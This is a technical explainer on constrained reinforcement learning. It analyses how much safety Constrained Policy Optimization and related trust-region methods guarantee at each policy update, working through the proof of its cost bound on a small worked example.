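# Constraint satisfaction at each policy update: what constrained policy optimization and trust-region safe reinforcement learning guarantee

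## Constrained reinforcement learning and the claim of safety at every update

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more separate costs under limits that a designer sets. The costs usually represent harms, such as a collision, an overloaded motor or a step into a forbidden area. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name, CPO, with an unusual guarantee that the agent should stay close to its cost limit after every learning update, not only when training ends.

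Most reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing must learn by trial and error. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a factory arm that learns to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm might flail at random and hit someone. A barrier or an automatic shutoff would deal with that case, but OpenAI expected that such physical fixes would not always exist for systems that work under a wider range of conditions.

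### A robot among hazards

The simplest robot in Safety Gym, Point, moves on a flat plane with one actuator for turning and another for driving. In one task it has to reach a series of goal positions, and circles on the ground mark hazards. The robot can drive through the circles, and that may well be the quickest route. Each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, so the robot may on average spend up to 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, which keeps the robot from memorizing one safe path.

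The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network. A state is the robot's situation, such as its position, its speed and the objects around it. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities unknown to the robot, and returns a reward. Training searches for a policy π with a high expected return J(π), the average total reward over all the runs the policy could produce.

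The theory usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Costs get the same treatment. If C_t is the cost at step t, the expected cost of a policy is

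J_C(π) = E[C_0 + γC_1 + γ²C_2 + …],

where E stands for the average over the policy's possible runs. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with a reward to maximize and one or more such costs, each with a limit d. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. For a small problem with known probabilities, linear programming gives the exact answer. For a robot with a neural network policy it does not help, and that gap is what CPO was meant to fill.

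A limit on expected cost applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can far exceed it. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in hazards meets a limit of 25, and so does a policy that avoids hazards in 39 of every 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in a hazard. Discounting also changes the scale of the limit. The CPO theorems concern discounted costs, while Ray and colleagues set their limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum. A robot that spends a steady 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards has an undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, but its discounted expected cost over an endless run is only 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

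Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step can discourage unsafe behavior, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm finds the fine that produces it. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, a penalty weight of 1 led to policies with massive constraint costs, while a weight of 5 led to policies that avoided those costs but never learned to earn any reward.

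### Advantages and small steps

In each round of training, the current policy controls the robot while the algorithm records what happens, and then an update changes the network's parameters to make a new policy. The update uses advantages to determine which actions to favor. The cost advantage of an action is how much more future cost it brings, on average, than the policy's usual behavior in that state. Suppose that near a hazard the robot can expect a future cost of 3 if it carries on as usual, and 5 if it first accelerates toward the goal. Accelerating then has a cost advantage of 2. The formula is A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), where V_C is the expected future cost from state s and Q_C is the same quantity when the robot takes action a first. Reward advantages are defined the same way for future reward, so larger is better.

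But these numbers describe only the old policy, in the states it visits. A new policy that drives faster reaches other states with other hazards, where the old estimates become less and less reliable. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, deals with this by keeping each new policy close to the last one.

Closeness here means closeness between probabilities. The total variation divergence between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and otherwise right, and the new one turns left with probability 0.6, the divergence is 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones:

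KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(a|s) log[π′(a|s) / π(a|s)], summed over the actions a.

For the same change, the KL divergence is about 0.02. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 has the same total variation of 0.1 but a KL divergence of about 0.17, because the new policy often does something the old one hardly ever did.

TRPO chooses the next policy π_{k+1} by solving

maximize E[A(s, a)] subject to average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ,

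where the states s come from runs of the old policy π_k, the actions a come from the candidate policy π, and A is the old policy's reward advantage. The policies that satisfy the KL condition form the trust region, and δ is the step size. Since the condition limits an average over states, a policy inside the trust region can still differ a great deal from the old one in a state that the robot rarely visits.

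CPO keeps this update and also requires each surrogate cost to be at most d. A surrogate cost is an estimate of the new policy's expected cost, based on the states visited by the old policy. This estimate can be too low, so the true expected cost may exceed d. The guarantee is based on a proved bound on how far it can exceed d.

### Safety while learning

Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for 10 million steps, with 30,000 steps between updates. Training therefore produced about 333 successive policies, each of which controlled the robot for about 30 episodes. It doesn't matter in a simulator if the first 332 are unsafe, but in a factory every one of them would control a physical arm.

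A limit on the final policy does not restrict the policies that came before it, so safety during training must be required separately. Ray and colleagues think safety during training will matter more with time, because interactions with people are hard to simulate well and developers will shift toward training in the real world. They measure both the expected cost of the policy and the average cost per step over the whole of training, which they call the cost rate. With their settings, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode met the limit. Many benchmark studies look only at the final policy's return and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

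The cost rate also has a limitation, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge, because it averages over all the policies in a training run. If half the policies incur a cost of 50 per episode and the other half incur none, the cost rate is 0.025, the same as if every policy incurred a cost of 25. Requiring each policy to stay within a limit of 25 would rule out the first run.

The standard way to solve a CMDP does not meet that demand. A Lagrangian method adds the cost to the objective as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. It maximizes J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), and after each round it changes the weight λ by the rule

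λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π_k) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Say that λ starts at 0, α is 0.01 and the current policy averages 60 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25. The weight rises to 0.35. By then the robot has already driven for 30 episodes at 60 unsafe steps each, and 0.35 may still be far too weak to change its behavior. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, add the opposite risk: if the weight starts too high, the agent learns too slowly.

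The lag can also cause constraint violations late in training. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method kept roughly to its cost limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. CPO has no built-in lag because it computes its penalty weights from scratch at every update.

Achiam and colleagues conclude that under a Lagrangian method only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) say in *PROSH* that these methods have no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy. The two positions are closer than they look, because the theory describes convergence as a limit reached under certain conditions, while a real training run stops after a finite number of updates, perhaps well short of that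 limit.

### What a guarantee can cover

Safety claims in this literature are about different things, and much confusion comes from mistaking a claim about one for a claim about another.

| Object of the guarantee | Meaning for the Point robot with a limit of 25 | Methods that aim for it |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy | After training, the robot averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode | Lagrangian methods |
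| Each policy that an update produces (per-update guarantee) | Each of the 333 policies averages at most 25, or 25 plus a stated slack | CPO and later trust-region methods |
| Each action taken (per-step guarantee) | The robot never enters a hazard, in training or afterward | Shields |

A shield is a component that checks each action the policy proposes against a safety rule and a model, and blocks or replaces actions that could break the rule. Because it sits between the policy and the environment, it can act before harm occurs, regardless of what the policy has learned.

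The last two rows differ more than they may seem to. Even if a per-update guarantee held with no slack and all 333 policies sat exactly at the limit, the training run would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. A robot that never enters a hazard has an expected cost of zero and meets any limit that a designer might reasonably set, but a robot that meets the limit can still enter hazards.

Whether 250,000 unsafe steps are a failure depends on what the cost represents. If each step adds a little wear to a tire, a budget is a natural constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues give a contrary example, the torque limit of a robot's motors, which has to hold at every step because exceeding it even once can cause irreversible damage. In a middle case, the cost is 1 on entering an irreversible failure state and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then essentially the discounted probability of failure, so a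 small limit on it does restrict rare disasters, but it limits only their probability, and one could still happen in the first episode.

### The 2017 claim and how others repeat it

In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim that CPO is the first broadly applicable method with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee applies to each policy, and "near" allows for some constraint violation. On the next page, in their discussion of related work, they drop that qualifier and write that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" for arbitrary classes of policies, including neural networks.

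Part of the explanation is that the paper contains more than one update. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that penalizes the new policy for its distance from the old one. In theory, this update would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps might be very small when γ is close to 1. They therefore replace the penalty with a trust region, which allows larger steps and a bounded violation. The program they ran approximates this second update, using samples and simplified versions of the objective and the constraints. The stronger sentence best fits the first update, but the second is the one called CPO, and the experiments test the approximation.

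Four years later, lead author Achiam (2021) made a milder claim in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writing that CPO "approximately enforces constraints at each policy update". He adds that approximation errors keep CPO from satisfying the constraints on harder tasks.

Other papers differ in how closely their descriptions of CPO follow the theorem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) stays close to it, saying that CPO bounds the worst-case violation at each update step. *CAPSULE* (2026), which proposes a rival method based on control theory, first credits CPO with enforcing safety constraints, then observes that CPO and related methods define safety in expectation and may still encounter violations. These two remarks are consistent only if the first refers to policies and the second to individual actions.

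The sharpest disagreement is between the survey and the ProSh paper. Kushwaha and colleagues write that CPO improves on the basic Lagrangian method by "ensuring each policy update is safe". They reprint the bound, including the excess it allows, and describe the result as near-constraint satisfaction that keeps training safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose own method is a kind of shield, accept that CPO and similar algorithms provide local bounds that help when the trust region is small, but argue that these methods give no formal guarantee "that the policy update step is safe, even late in the training".

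The survey and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues discuss the same 2017 paper. The survey counts a policy as safe even if it may exceed its limit by a bounded amount, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not accept. How much this disagreement matters in practice depends on the size of the bound.

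## How the bound on one update's cost is proved

CPO has to accept or reject a new policy before running it on the robot, so it relies on the surrogate cost. The proof bounding the surrogate's error starts from an exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies, then replaces each quantity that is hard to compute with a larger one that is easier to handle. Some of these replacements loosen the bound only slightly, while others make it many times looser.

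### An update that breaks its limit

A small example shows where the surrogate goes wrong. A robot starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 with probability p; otherwise it stops. In state 2 it touches a hazard with probability q, at a cost of 1. The episode then ends in an absorbing state, which the robot never leaves and where the cost is zero. The robot can touch the hazard at most once, one step after the start, so its expected discounted cost is γpq.

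If γ is 0.99 and both probabilities are 0.1, the expected cost is 0.0099, which is under a limit of 0.03. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.2, perhaps because a reward lies beyond the hazard, the expected cost becomes 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0396, and the new policy exceeds the limit.

The surrogate cost gives no sign of this. It takes the old cost of 0.0099 and adds the effect of the new actions in each state:

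- In state 1, the robot's chance of moving on rises by 0.1. Under the old policy, a robot that arrives in state 2 has an expected cost of 0.1, one step later. The addition is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099.
- In state 2, the robot's chance of touching the hazard rises by 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the cost of each visit. But the old policy reaches state 2 in only one episode out of ten, so after discounting, the addition is again 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099.

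The total is 0.0297, which meets the limit on paper.

The error comes from using the old policy's rate of visits to state 2. The new policy goes there in one episode out of five, twice as often, so the extra risk in state 2 should count twice as much. If p′ and q′ are the new probabilities, the missing term is γ(p′ − p)(q′ − q), which is 0.0099 here, the whole gap between 0.0297 and 0.0396.

The surrogate is exact when only one of the two probabilities changes, because the missing term is a product of the two changes. It can also be too high. If p rises to 0.2 while q falls to 0.05, the surrogate cost is about 0.0149 and the true cost is 0.0099. The error shrinks faster than the changes do. Raising both probabilities to 0.11 instead of 0.2 makes each change ten times smaller and the error a hundred times smaller, which is the basic reason for taking small steps.

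### The exact difference between two policies

To treat the general case, we need a way to say how much time a policy spends in each state. The discounted state distribution of a policy π is

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s_0 = s) + γP(s_1 = s) + γ²P(s_2 = s) + …],

where P(s_t = s) is the probability that the robot is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the states add up to 1. In the example, the old policy has a weight of 0.01 on state 1 and about 0.001 on state 2. The other 0.989 falls on the absorbing state, because the discounted sum goes on forever even though nothing more happens.

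With this distribution, the difference in expected cost between a new policy π′ and an old policy π is

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

In the performance difference identity, the advantage A_C is computed for the old policy, but the states and actions are drawn from the new one. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved this identity for rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and the same argument works for costs.

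At each step of a run under the new policy π′, the proof adds γV_C(s_{t+1}) to the cost C_t and subtracts V_C(s_t), where V_C is the expected future cost under the old policy π. When the steps are discounted and summed, the added terms cancel except for −V_C(s_0), whose average is −J_C(π). The discounted sum of C_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t) therefore has an average of J_C(π′) − J_C(π). Given the state and the action, the average of C_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t) is the cost advantage of that action, so the difference in cost between the policies equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages. The proof has used no inequality so far, so this equality is exact.

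The identity is hard to use for choosing an update, however, because it needs the states that the new policy would visit. To evaluate a thousand candidate policies, the robot would have to try out all thousand. CPO therefore uses the old policy's states:

surrogate cost = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′.

The actions still come from the new policy. The algorithm can compute the new policy's action probabilities in any recorded state and reweight the data to match, so only the states are out of date.

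The surrogate's error hardly matters for very small steps. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note that the surrogate for the return has the same value and gradient as the true return at the old policy, a result from Kakade and Langford. The same is true in the two-state example, because the missing term is a product of two changes. But Schulman and colleagues also point out that matching gradients don't determine how large a step is safe. Determining that requires a bound on the error.

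### Bounding the surrogate's error

Let Ā(s) stand for the old policy's cost advantage in state s, averaged over the new policy's actions. Subtracting the surrogate from the true cost leaves

error = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)] Ā(s), summed over the states s.

So an error arises only if the new policy both visits some states more or less often than the old one and behaves differently in a way that matters for cost. Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps.

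**Hölder's inequality.** In the version they use, the inequality says that a sum of products is never larger than the total absolute size of one factor times the largest absolute value of the other. This gives

|error| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖ρ_π′ − ρ_π‖₁ × ε_C.

Here ‖ρ_π′ − ρ_π‖₁ is the absolute change in each state's weight, summed over all states. The worst-case cost advantage ε_C is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) over all states.

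Hölder's inequality treats every change in state weight as if it happened in the worst state and raised the cost. In the example, Ā is 0.0099 in state 1, 0.1 in state 2 and 0 in the absorbing state, so ε_C = 0.1. The new policy shifts a weight of 0.00099 from the absorbing state to state 2. Only the gain in state 2 affects the cost, but the inequality also counts the loss in the absorbing state, even though Ā is 0 there. The bound is therefore 0.0198, twice the true error.

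*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of this waste. Both state distributions add up to 1, so any weight one state gains must come from others, and only differences in advantage between states can affect the error. The paper therefore replaces the largest absolute advantage with half the difference between the highest and lowest advantages. In the example, that is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the bound at this step equals the true error. Achiam and colleagues expected that other ways of handling this product might lead to useful new bounds.

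**The shift in state distribution.** The bound still contains ρ_π′, which the algorithm doesn't have. Achiam and colleagues remove it with a lemma:

‖ρ_π′ − ρ_π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × E[TV(π′, π)(s)], with s drawn from ρ_π.

TV is the total variation divergence, and its average runs over the old policy's states, so the old data are enough to estimate it.

The lemma follows from an exact expression for the shift. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state to another under π, with P_π′ the same for the new policy. Then

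ρ_π′ − ρ_π = γ(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(P_π′ − P_π)ρ_π.

The term (P_π′ − P_π)ρ_π is the change in state weights when the robot starts from the old policy's states and takes one step under the new policy instead of the old one. The robot can end up in a different state only if it takes a different action, so the absolute values of this term's entries sum to at most twice the average total variation. The inverse matrix adds up the effects of this change over all later steps. It equals I + γP_π′ + γ²P_π′² + …, and each power of P_π′ moves weight between states without creating any, so the inverse can enlarge the total by a factor of at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

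The factor of 1/(1 − γ) covers a worst case in which one different action puts the robot on a different path for good. This is realistic for some robots, such as one that can drive off a ledge. In the two-state example, however, every path ends in the same absorbing state after at most two steps, so the difference vanishes almost at once. The true shift is 0.00198, but the lemma only guarantees that it is at most about 0.218. Using the lemma's value instead of the true one makes the bound on the error 110 times as large, about 2.18, which is already more than twice the highest cost any policy in the example can have (0.99).

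**From total variation to KL divergence.** CPO's trust region limits the average KL divergence, so the proof has to express total variation in terms of KL. Pinsker's inequality does this in each state:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

When the robot's chance of taking an action rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.044, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.149 on the total variation, about 1.5 times the actual value.

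The proof then applies Jensen's inequality, by which an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. This step lets the bound use the average KL divergence over states, which is the quantity CPO limits, but it loosens the bound considerably when the policy changes in only a few states. The robot in the example changes its behavior in states that carry 1.1 percent of the discounted weight, so the KL divergence averaged over all states is only about 0.0005. The square root shrinks much less than the average does, so the bound rises by another factor of 9.5.

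The losses multiply along the way:

| Stage of the proof | Bound on the surrogate's error in the example |
|---|---|
| True error | 0.0099 |
| After Hölder's inequality | 0.0198 |
| After the lemma on state distributions | 2.18 |
| After Pinsker's inequality | 3.24 |
| After Jensen's inequality | 30.9 |

In this case, most of the looseness comes from the lemma and from Jensen's inequality. Both are loose here because the discounted sum treats a two-step episode as an endless run spent almost entirely in a state where nothing happens. Jensen's inequality would add little looseness in a task where the robot keeps moving and its behavior changes about equally in every state.

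Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, meaning that both sides are zero when the new policy is the same as the old one. This guarantees that keeping the old policy is always an option in their algorithm, but it doesn't establish how close the bound is once the policy changes.

### Proposition 2

Putting the steps together gives an upper bound on the new policy's cost:

J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate cost + √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)² × √(average KL).

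CPO accepts only policies whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence is at most δ. Substituting these two limits gives the paper's Proposition 2:

**J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².**

The second term is the slack, the amount by which the true expected cost may exceed the limit. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a total over the run. The other comes from the lemma, which accounts for the effect of one different action on all later states. At γ = 0.99, the two factors together multiply the rest of the expression by 10,000.

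In the example, with the update's own average KL divergence in place of δ, the slack is about 31. Proposition 2 therefore bounds the new policy's expected cost at about 31. This is true but of no practical use for this update, because no policy's expected cost can exceed 0.99. Simpler reasoning gives a tighter bound on the error. Two distributions that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, so Hölder's inequality alone limits the error to 1/(1 − γ) × 2 × ε_C, or 20.

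The bound correctly describes how the danger depends on the size of the step. If both probabilities rise only to 0.11, the slack falls from 31 to 0.34, because the policies are closer and ε_C shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. That slack is still far larger than the true error of 0.0001, and exceeding a cost limit of 0.03 by 0.34 would be a serious violation. A designer can make the slack as small as desired by taking small enough steps. This example doesn't show how large the slack is at the settings researchers use.

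Proposition 2 bounds the new policy's cost relative to d rather than the previous policy's cost, so the slack doesn't build up from one update to the next. After the bad update in the example, the robot's true cost is 0.0396. If CPO measures that cost correctly, the next update has to bring the surrogate down to 0.03 or less. One way is to lower q alone to 0.15, in which case the surrogate and the true cost are both 0.0297. Another is to lower both probabilities to about 0.176. The surrogate would then be exactly 0.03 and the true cost about 0.0306, which still violates the limit but by much less than before. If no policy in the trust region meets the surrogate limit, the CPO update has no solution and Proposition 2 doesn't apply.

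The paper also proves that each trust-region update can lower the expected return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the worst-case reward advantage, defined in the same way as ε_C. This bound also applies to CPO, so the theory allows a single update to make the robot both less safe and worse at its task, within bounds of the same form.

### Where the bound came from

The proof combines ideas from fifteen years of work on a question about rewards: how can a learning algorithm be sure that its next policy is no worse than the last? Kakade and Langford answered it for one kind of update, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α at each step and some other policy with probability α. The chance that the robot has never followed the other policy before step t is (1 − α)^t, and as long as it hasn't, its states have the same distribution as before. This let them bound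 the possible harm by

2α²γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))],

where ε is now the worst-case advantage of the other policy. They report that a two-state example shows their bound to be tight for every α, though they don't give the example.

The update from 0.1 to 0.2 happens to be such a mixture. The other policy always moves on and always touches the hazard, and α is 1/9. Reversed to apply to costs, the 2002 bound limits the error to about 18, compared with 31 from Proposition 2. Kakade and Langford get a lower limit here because they track the probability that the robot has already departed from its old behavior. That probability can't exceed 1, while the lemma in the CPO proof has no such cap.

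Neural networks don't usually change by mixing two policies, so later researchers looked for bounds that would cover any pair of policies. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, proposed algorithms that choose each new policy by maximizing a lower bound on its improvement. Schulman and colleagues proved a similar bound two years later for general stochastic policies:

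J(π′) ≥ surrogate return − 4γε/(1 − γ)² × (max TV)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and max TV is the largest total variation in any state. In the two-state example, the corresponding bound on the cost error is about 356, mainly because touching the hazard has an advantage of 0.9.

The maximum over states is also impractical, because no one can check every state in a large or unknown environment, and a big change in one rarely visited state can make the bound too loose to be useful. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum KL divergence in their algorithm with an average, a change they called a heuristic. The average worked about as well as the maximum in their experiments, but their theorem didn't cover it.

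Achiam (2016) closed that gap in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* with the lemma on state distributions. In the example, the maximum total variation is 0.1, which is 91 times the average of 0.0011. The 2017 paper reuses the lemma and its proof, adds the upper bound needed for costs, and acknowledges Peter Chen, who had independently found an equivalent bound. Metelli and colleagues later proved the same lemma in their extended version of the 2013 work, also replacing a maximum over states with an average.

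The older bound contains the square of the total variation and the newer one only its first power, but the newer bound is no looser because ε_C contributes the second factor. Under the old policy's actions, the average advantage in every state is zero, so if the new policy's actions are nearly the same, Ā(s) must be close to zero. Achiam and colleagues show that replacing ε_C by its largest possible value for a given total variation, and the average total variation over states by the maximum, gives the earlier bounds up to constant factors.

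Achiam's 2016 paper also covers the case where the algorithm has only estimates of the advantages. The penalty on total variation in each state then grows by twice the estimate's largest error in that state. In practice, the sizes of these errors are unknown because the true advantages are unknown.

More recent work suggests that much of the looseness comes from describing short episodes with a discount factor. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with training language models, where a response has a limited length T and developers don't discount the reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is infinite at γ = 1, so the paper derives a new bound, in which the error is at most 2ξT(T − 1)(max TV)² and ξ is the largest absolute reward for a whole response. T plays the role of 1/(1 − γ). The bound applies to the two-state example if we leave the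 cost undiscounted and use it in place of the reward. With T = 2 and ξ = 1, the bound is 0.04, and the true error is 0.01. Proposition 2 is looser because it effectively assumes a horizon of 100 steps for the same two-step task.

That advantage disappears for long episodes, because T(T − 1) grows about as fast as T². For long responses, Qi and colleagues prefer a second bound, 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variations over all the steps. Their proof uses the fact that a total variation cannot exceed 1, much as Kakade and Langford used the same limit on a probability.

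### Keeping or dropping the error term

Once there is a bound on the surrogate's error, the obvious approach is to add it to the surrogate and require the sum to stay under the limit. The penalized update that Achiam and colleagues derive before CPO does exactly that. It requires

surrogate cost + β√(average KL) ≤ d,

where β is at least √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)². It also subtracts a similar penalty from the objective, to make sure that the return never falls.

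The proof that this penalized update keeps every policy within the limit is by induction. If the current policy meets the limit, it also satisfies the update's condition, because its KL divergence from itself is zero and its surrogate cost equals its true cost. The update therefore has at least one solution. The left side of the condition is an upper bound on the true cost of whichever policy the update picks, and the condition requires this bound to be at most d, so the next policy also meets the limit. If the first policy is feasible and the algorithm computes everything exactly, every later policy meets the limit.

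The drawback is that β is large. Because ε_C depends on the new policy, fixing β before the search starts requires a value that works for every candidate. In his 2016 paper, Achiam does this for rewards by taking the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. In the two-state example, the largest absolute cost advantage is 0.9, which makes β about 12,600. The policy with both probabilities at 0.2 would correctly fail the test by a wide margin, but so would nearly every other candidate. If both probabilities start at 0.1 and rise by the same amount, the largest rise that passes is about 0.0000065.

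The true cost reaches the limit of 0.03 when both probabilities are about 0.174. At that rate, the robot would need more than 11,000 updates to get near the limit, while Ray and colleagues' training runs had about 333. Recomputing ε_C for each candidate policy would allow a much larger first rise, about 0.0024, but it would require finding a maximum over all states for every candidate, which is rarely possible outside small problems.

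Schulman and colleagues had the same problem with rewards. The penalty their theory recommended would have made the steps very small, so they dropped it and limited the KL divergence directly. CPO does the same for costs, so the error term no longer appears in the constraint and the steps can be as large as δ allows. In the example, a step size of 0.0005 is enough to allow the update from 0.1 to 0.2.

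CPO drops the term from the constraint, but the error remains and appears in Proposition 2 as slack above the limit. With the penalized update, the robot learns more slowly than with CPO, but the theory guarantees no violations. For the CPO update in the example, the theory guarantees only that the expected cost is at most about 31.

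## What the bound assumes and how large a violation it allows

Proposition 2 describes an ideal CPO update. It assumes that:

- the new policy has a surrogate cost of at most d and an average KL divergence from the old policy of at most δ;
- the algorithm knows the old policy's expected cost, cost advantages and state distribution exactly;
- the expected cost is a discounted sum over an endless run, in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

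The guarantee on cost holds for any new policy within both limits, even if the program solving the update doesn't find the best one. The guarantee on reward is easier to lose, because its proof relies on the old policy being one of the options. This ensures that the best option has an estimated reward at least as high as the old policy's. If the old policy is already over the cost limit, it isn't an option, and the reward bound no longer applies.

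### How CPO computes an update

Solving the ideal update directly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues replaced it with a simpler problem. Their program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses the data to estimate four quantities:

- g, the gradient of the return with respect to the network's parameters;
- b, the gradient of the expected cost;
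- H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, which describes how quickly the policy's behavior changes as the parameters move;
- c = J_C(π_k) − d, the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is under).

If x is the change in the parameters, the simpler problem is

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The return and the cost are now linear in x, and the KL divergence is quadratic. Both approximations are good for small steps but can be noticeably wrong for larger ones. In the two-state example, suppose the network produces each probability by passing a parameter θ through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 requires raising θ by 0.81. The slope at 0.1 is 0.09, so the linear formula predicts a rise of 0.073 in each probability instead of 0.1. The linear estimate of the new policy's cost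 is 0.0244, while the surrogate cost is 0.0297 and the true cost is 0.0396. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence in each state is 0.030, and the true value is 0.044.

The simpler problem still has one unknown for every parameter. Its dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the prices of the constraints, has only two unknowns when there is a single cost. One is λ, the price of moving away from the old policy, and the other is ν, the penalty weight on the cost. Achiam and colleagues derive a formula for both, and the step is then

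x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νb).

If the cost limit doesn't restrict the step, ν is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. The formula requires H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, but inverting H, which has thousands of rows, takes too much computation. The program instead approximates the two vectors with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with other vectors and improves its answer iteratively.

The computed step only approximately solves an approximate problem, so the new policy may break either limit. The estimates that go into the problem are also inexact. Cost advantages come from generalized advantage estimation, which combines the costs observed later in an episode with the predictions of a second neural network trained to estimate V_C. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. At 1, the estimate uses all the later costs and is noisy. At lower values, it depends more on the network,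 whose errors bias the result. Achiam and colleagues found that a setting of 1 worked for their simplest robot, but for the four-legged and humanoid robots it led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. For example, when a policy is over its limit, an overestimated gradient makes too small a correction look sufficient. They chose 0.5 for these robots.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how inaccurate such estimates can be. They studied rewards, not costs, in TRPO and in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler method that also discourages large policy changes. For a simulated humanoid, they compared gradients from the usual batch of about 2,000 steps with a nearly exact gradient from ten million steps. The correlation was poor, sometimes zero or negative, and it got worse as training went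 on. On a walking task, the value network's predictions were off by about 50 percent, although the agent kept improving.

Ilyas and colleagues found that larger batches give much better gradient estimates. The CPO experiments used batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, so the results from Ilyas and colleagues probably overstate the error in CPO's reward gradient. The cost gradient could be less accurate than the reward gradient if unsafe events are rare.

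### What the line search checks

The proposed step may break the limits, so the program tests it with a backtracking line search before adopting it. The search tries the full step first, then shorter steps in the same direction, until the batch estimates of the new policy's surrogate cost and KL divergence are within their limits.

In the two-state example with a limit of 0.028, the linear formula would accept the update from 0.1 to 0.2 because it estimates the cost at 0.0244, but the line search would reject it because the surrogate cost is 0.0297. With the original limit of 0.03, the update would pass both tests and still violate the limit. The line search can correct the errors of the linear and quadratic formulas but not the surrogate's error, because the new policy hasn't yet visited any states.

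The line search can't detect sampling error either, because it uses the same batch that produced the step. Suppose the robot often drove close to a hazard in one batch and, by luck, hardly ever touched it. The estimated advantages then favor driving close to hazards, and the line search accepts the change based on the same episodes. A new batch would give an independent check, but collecting it would require running more episodes with the old policy.

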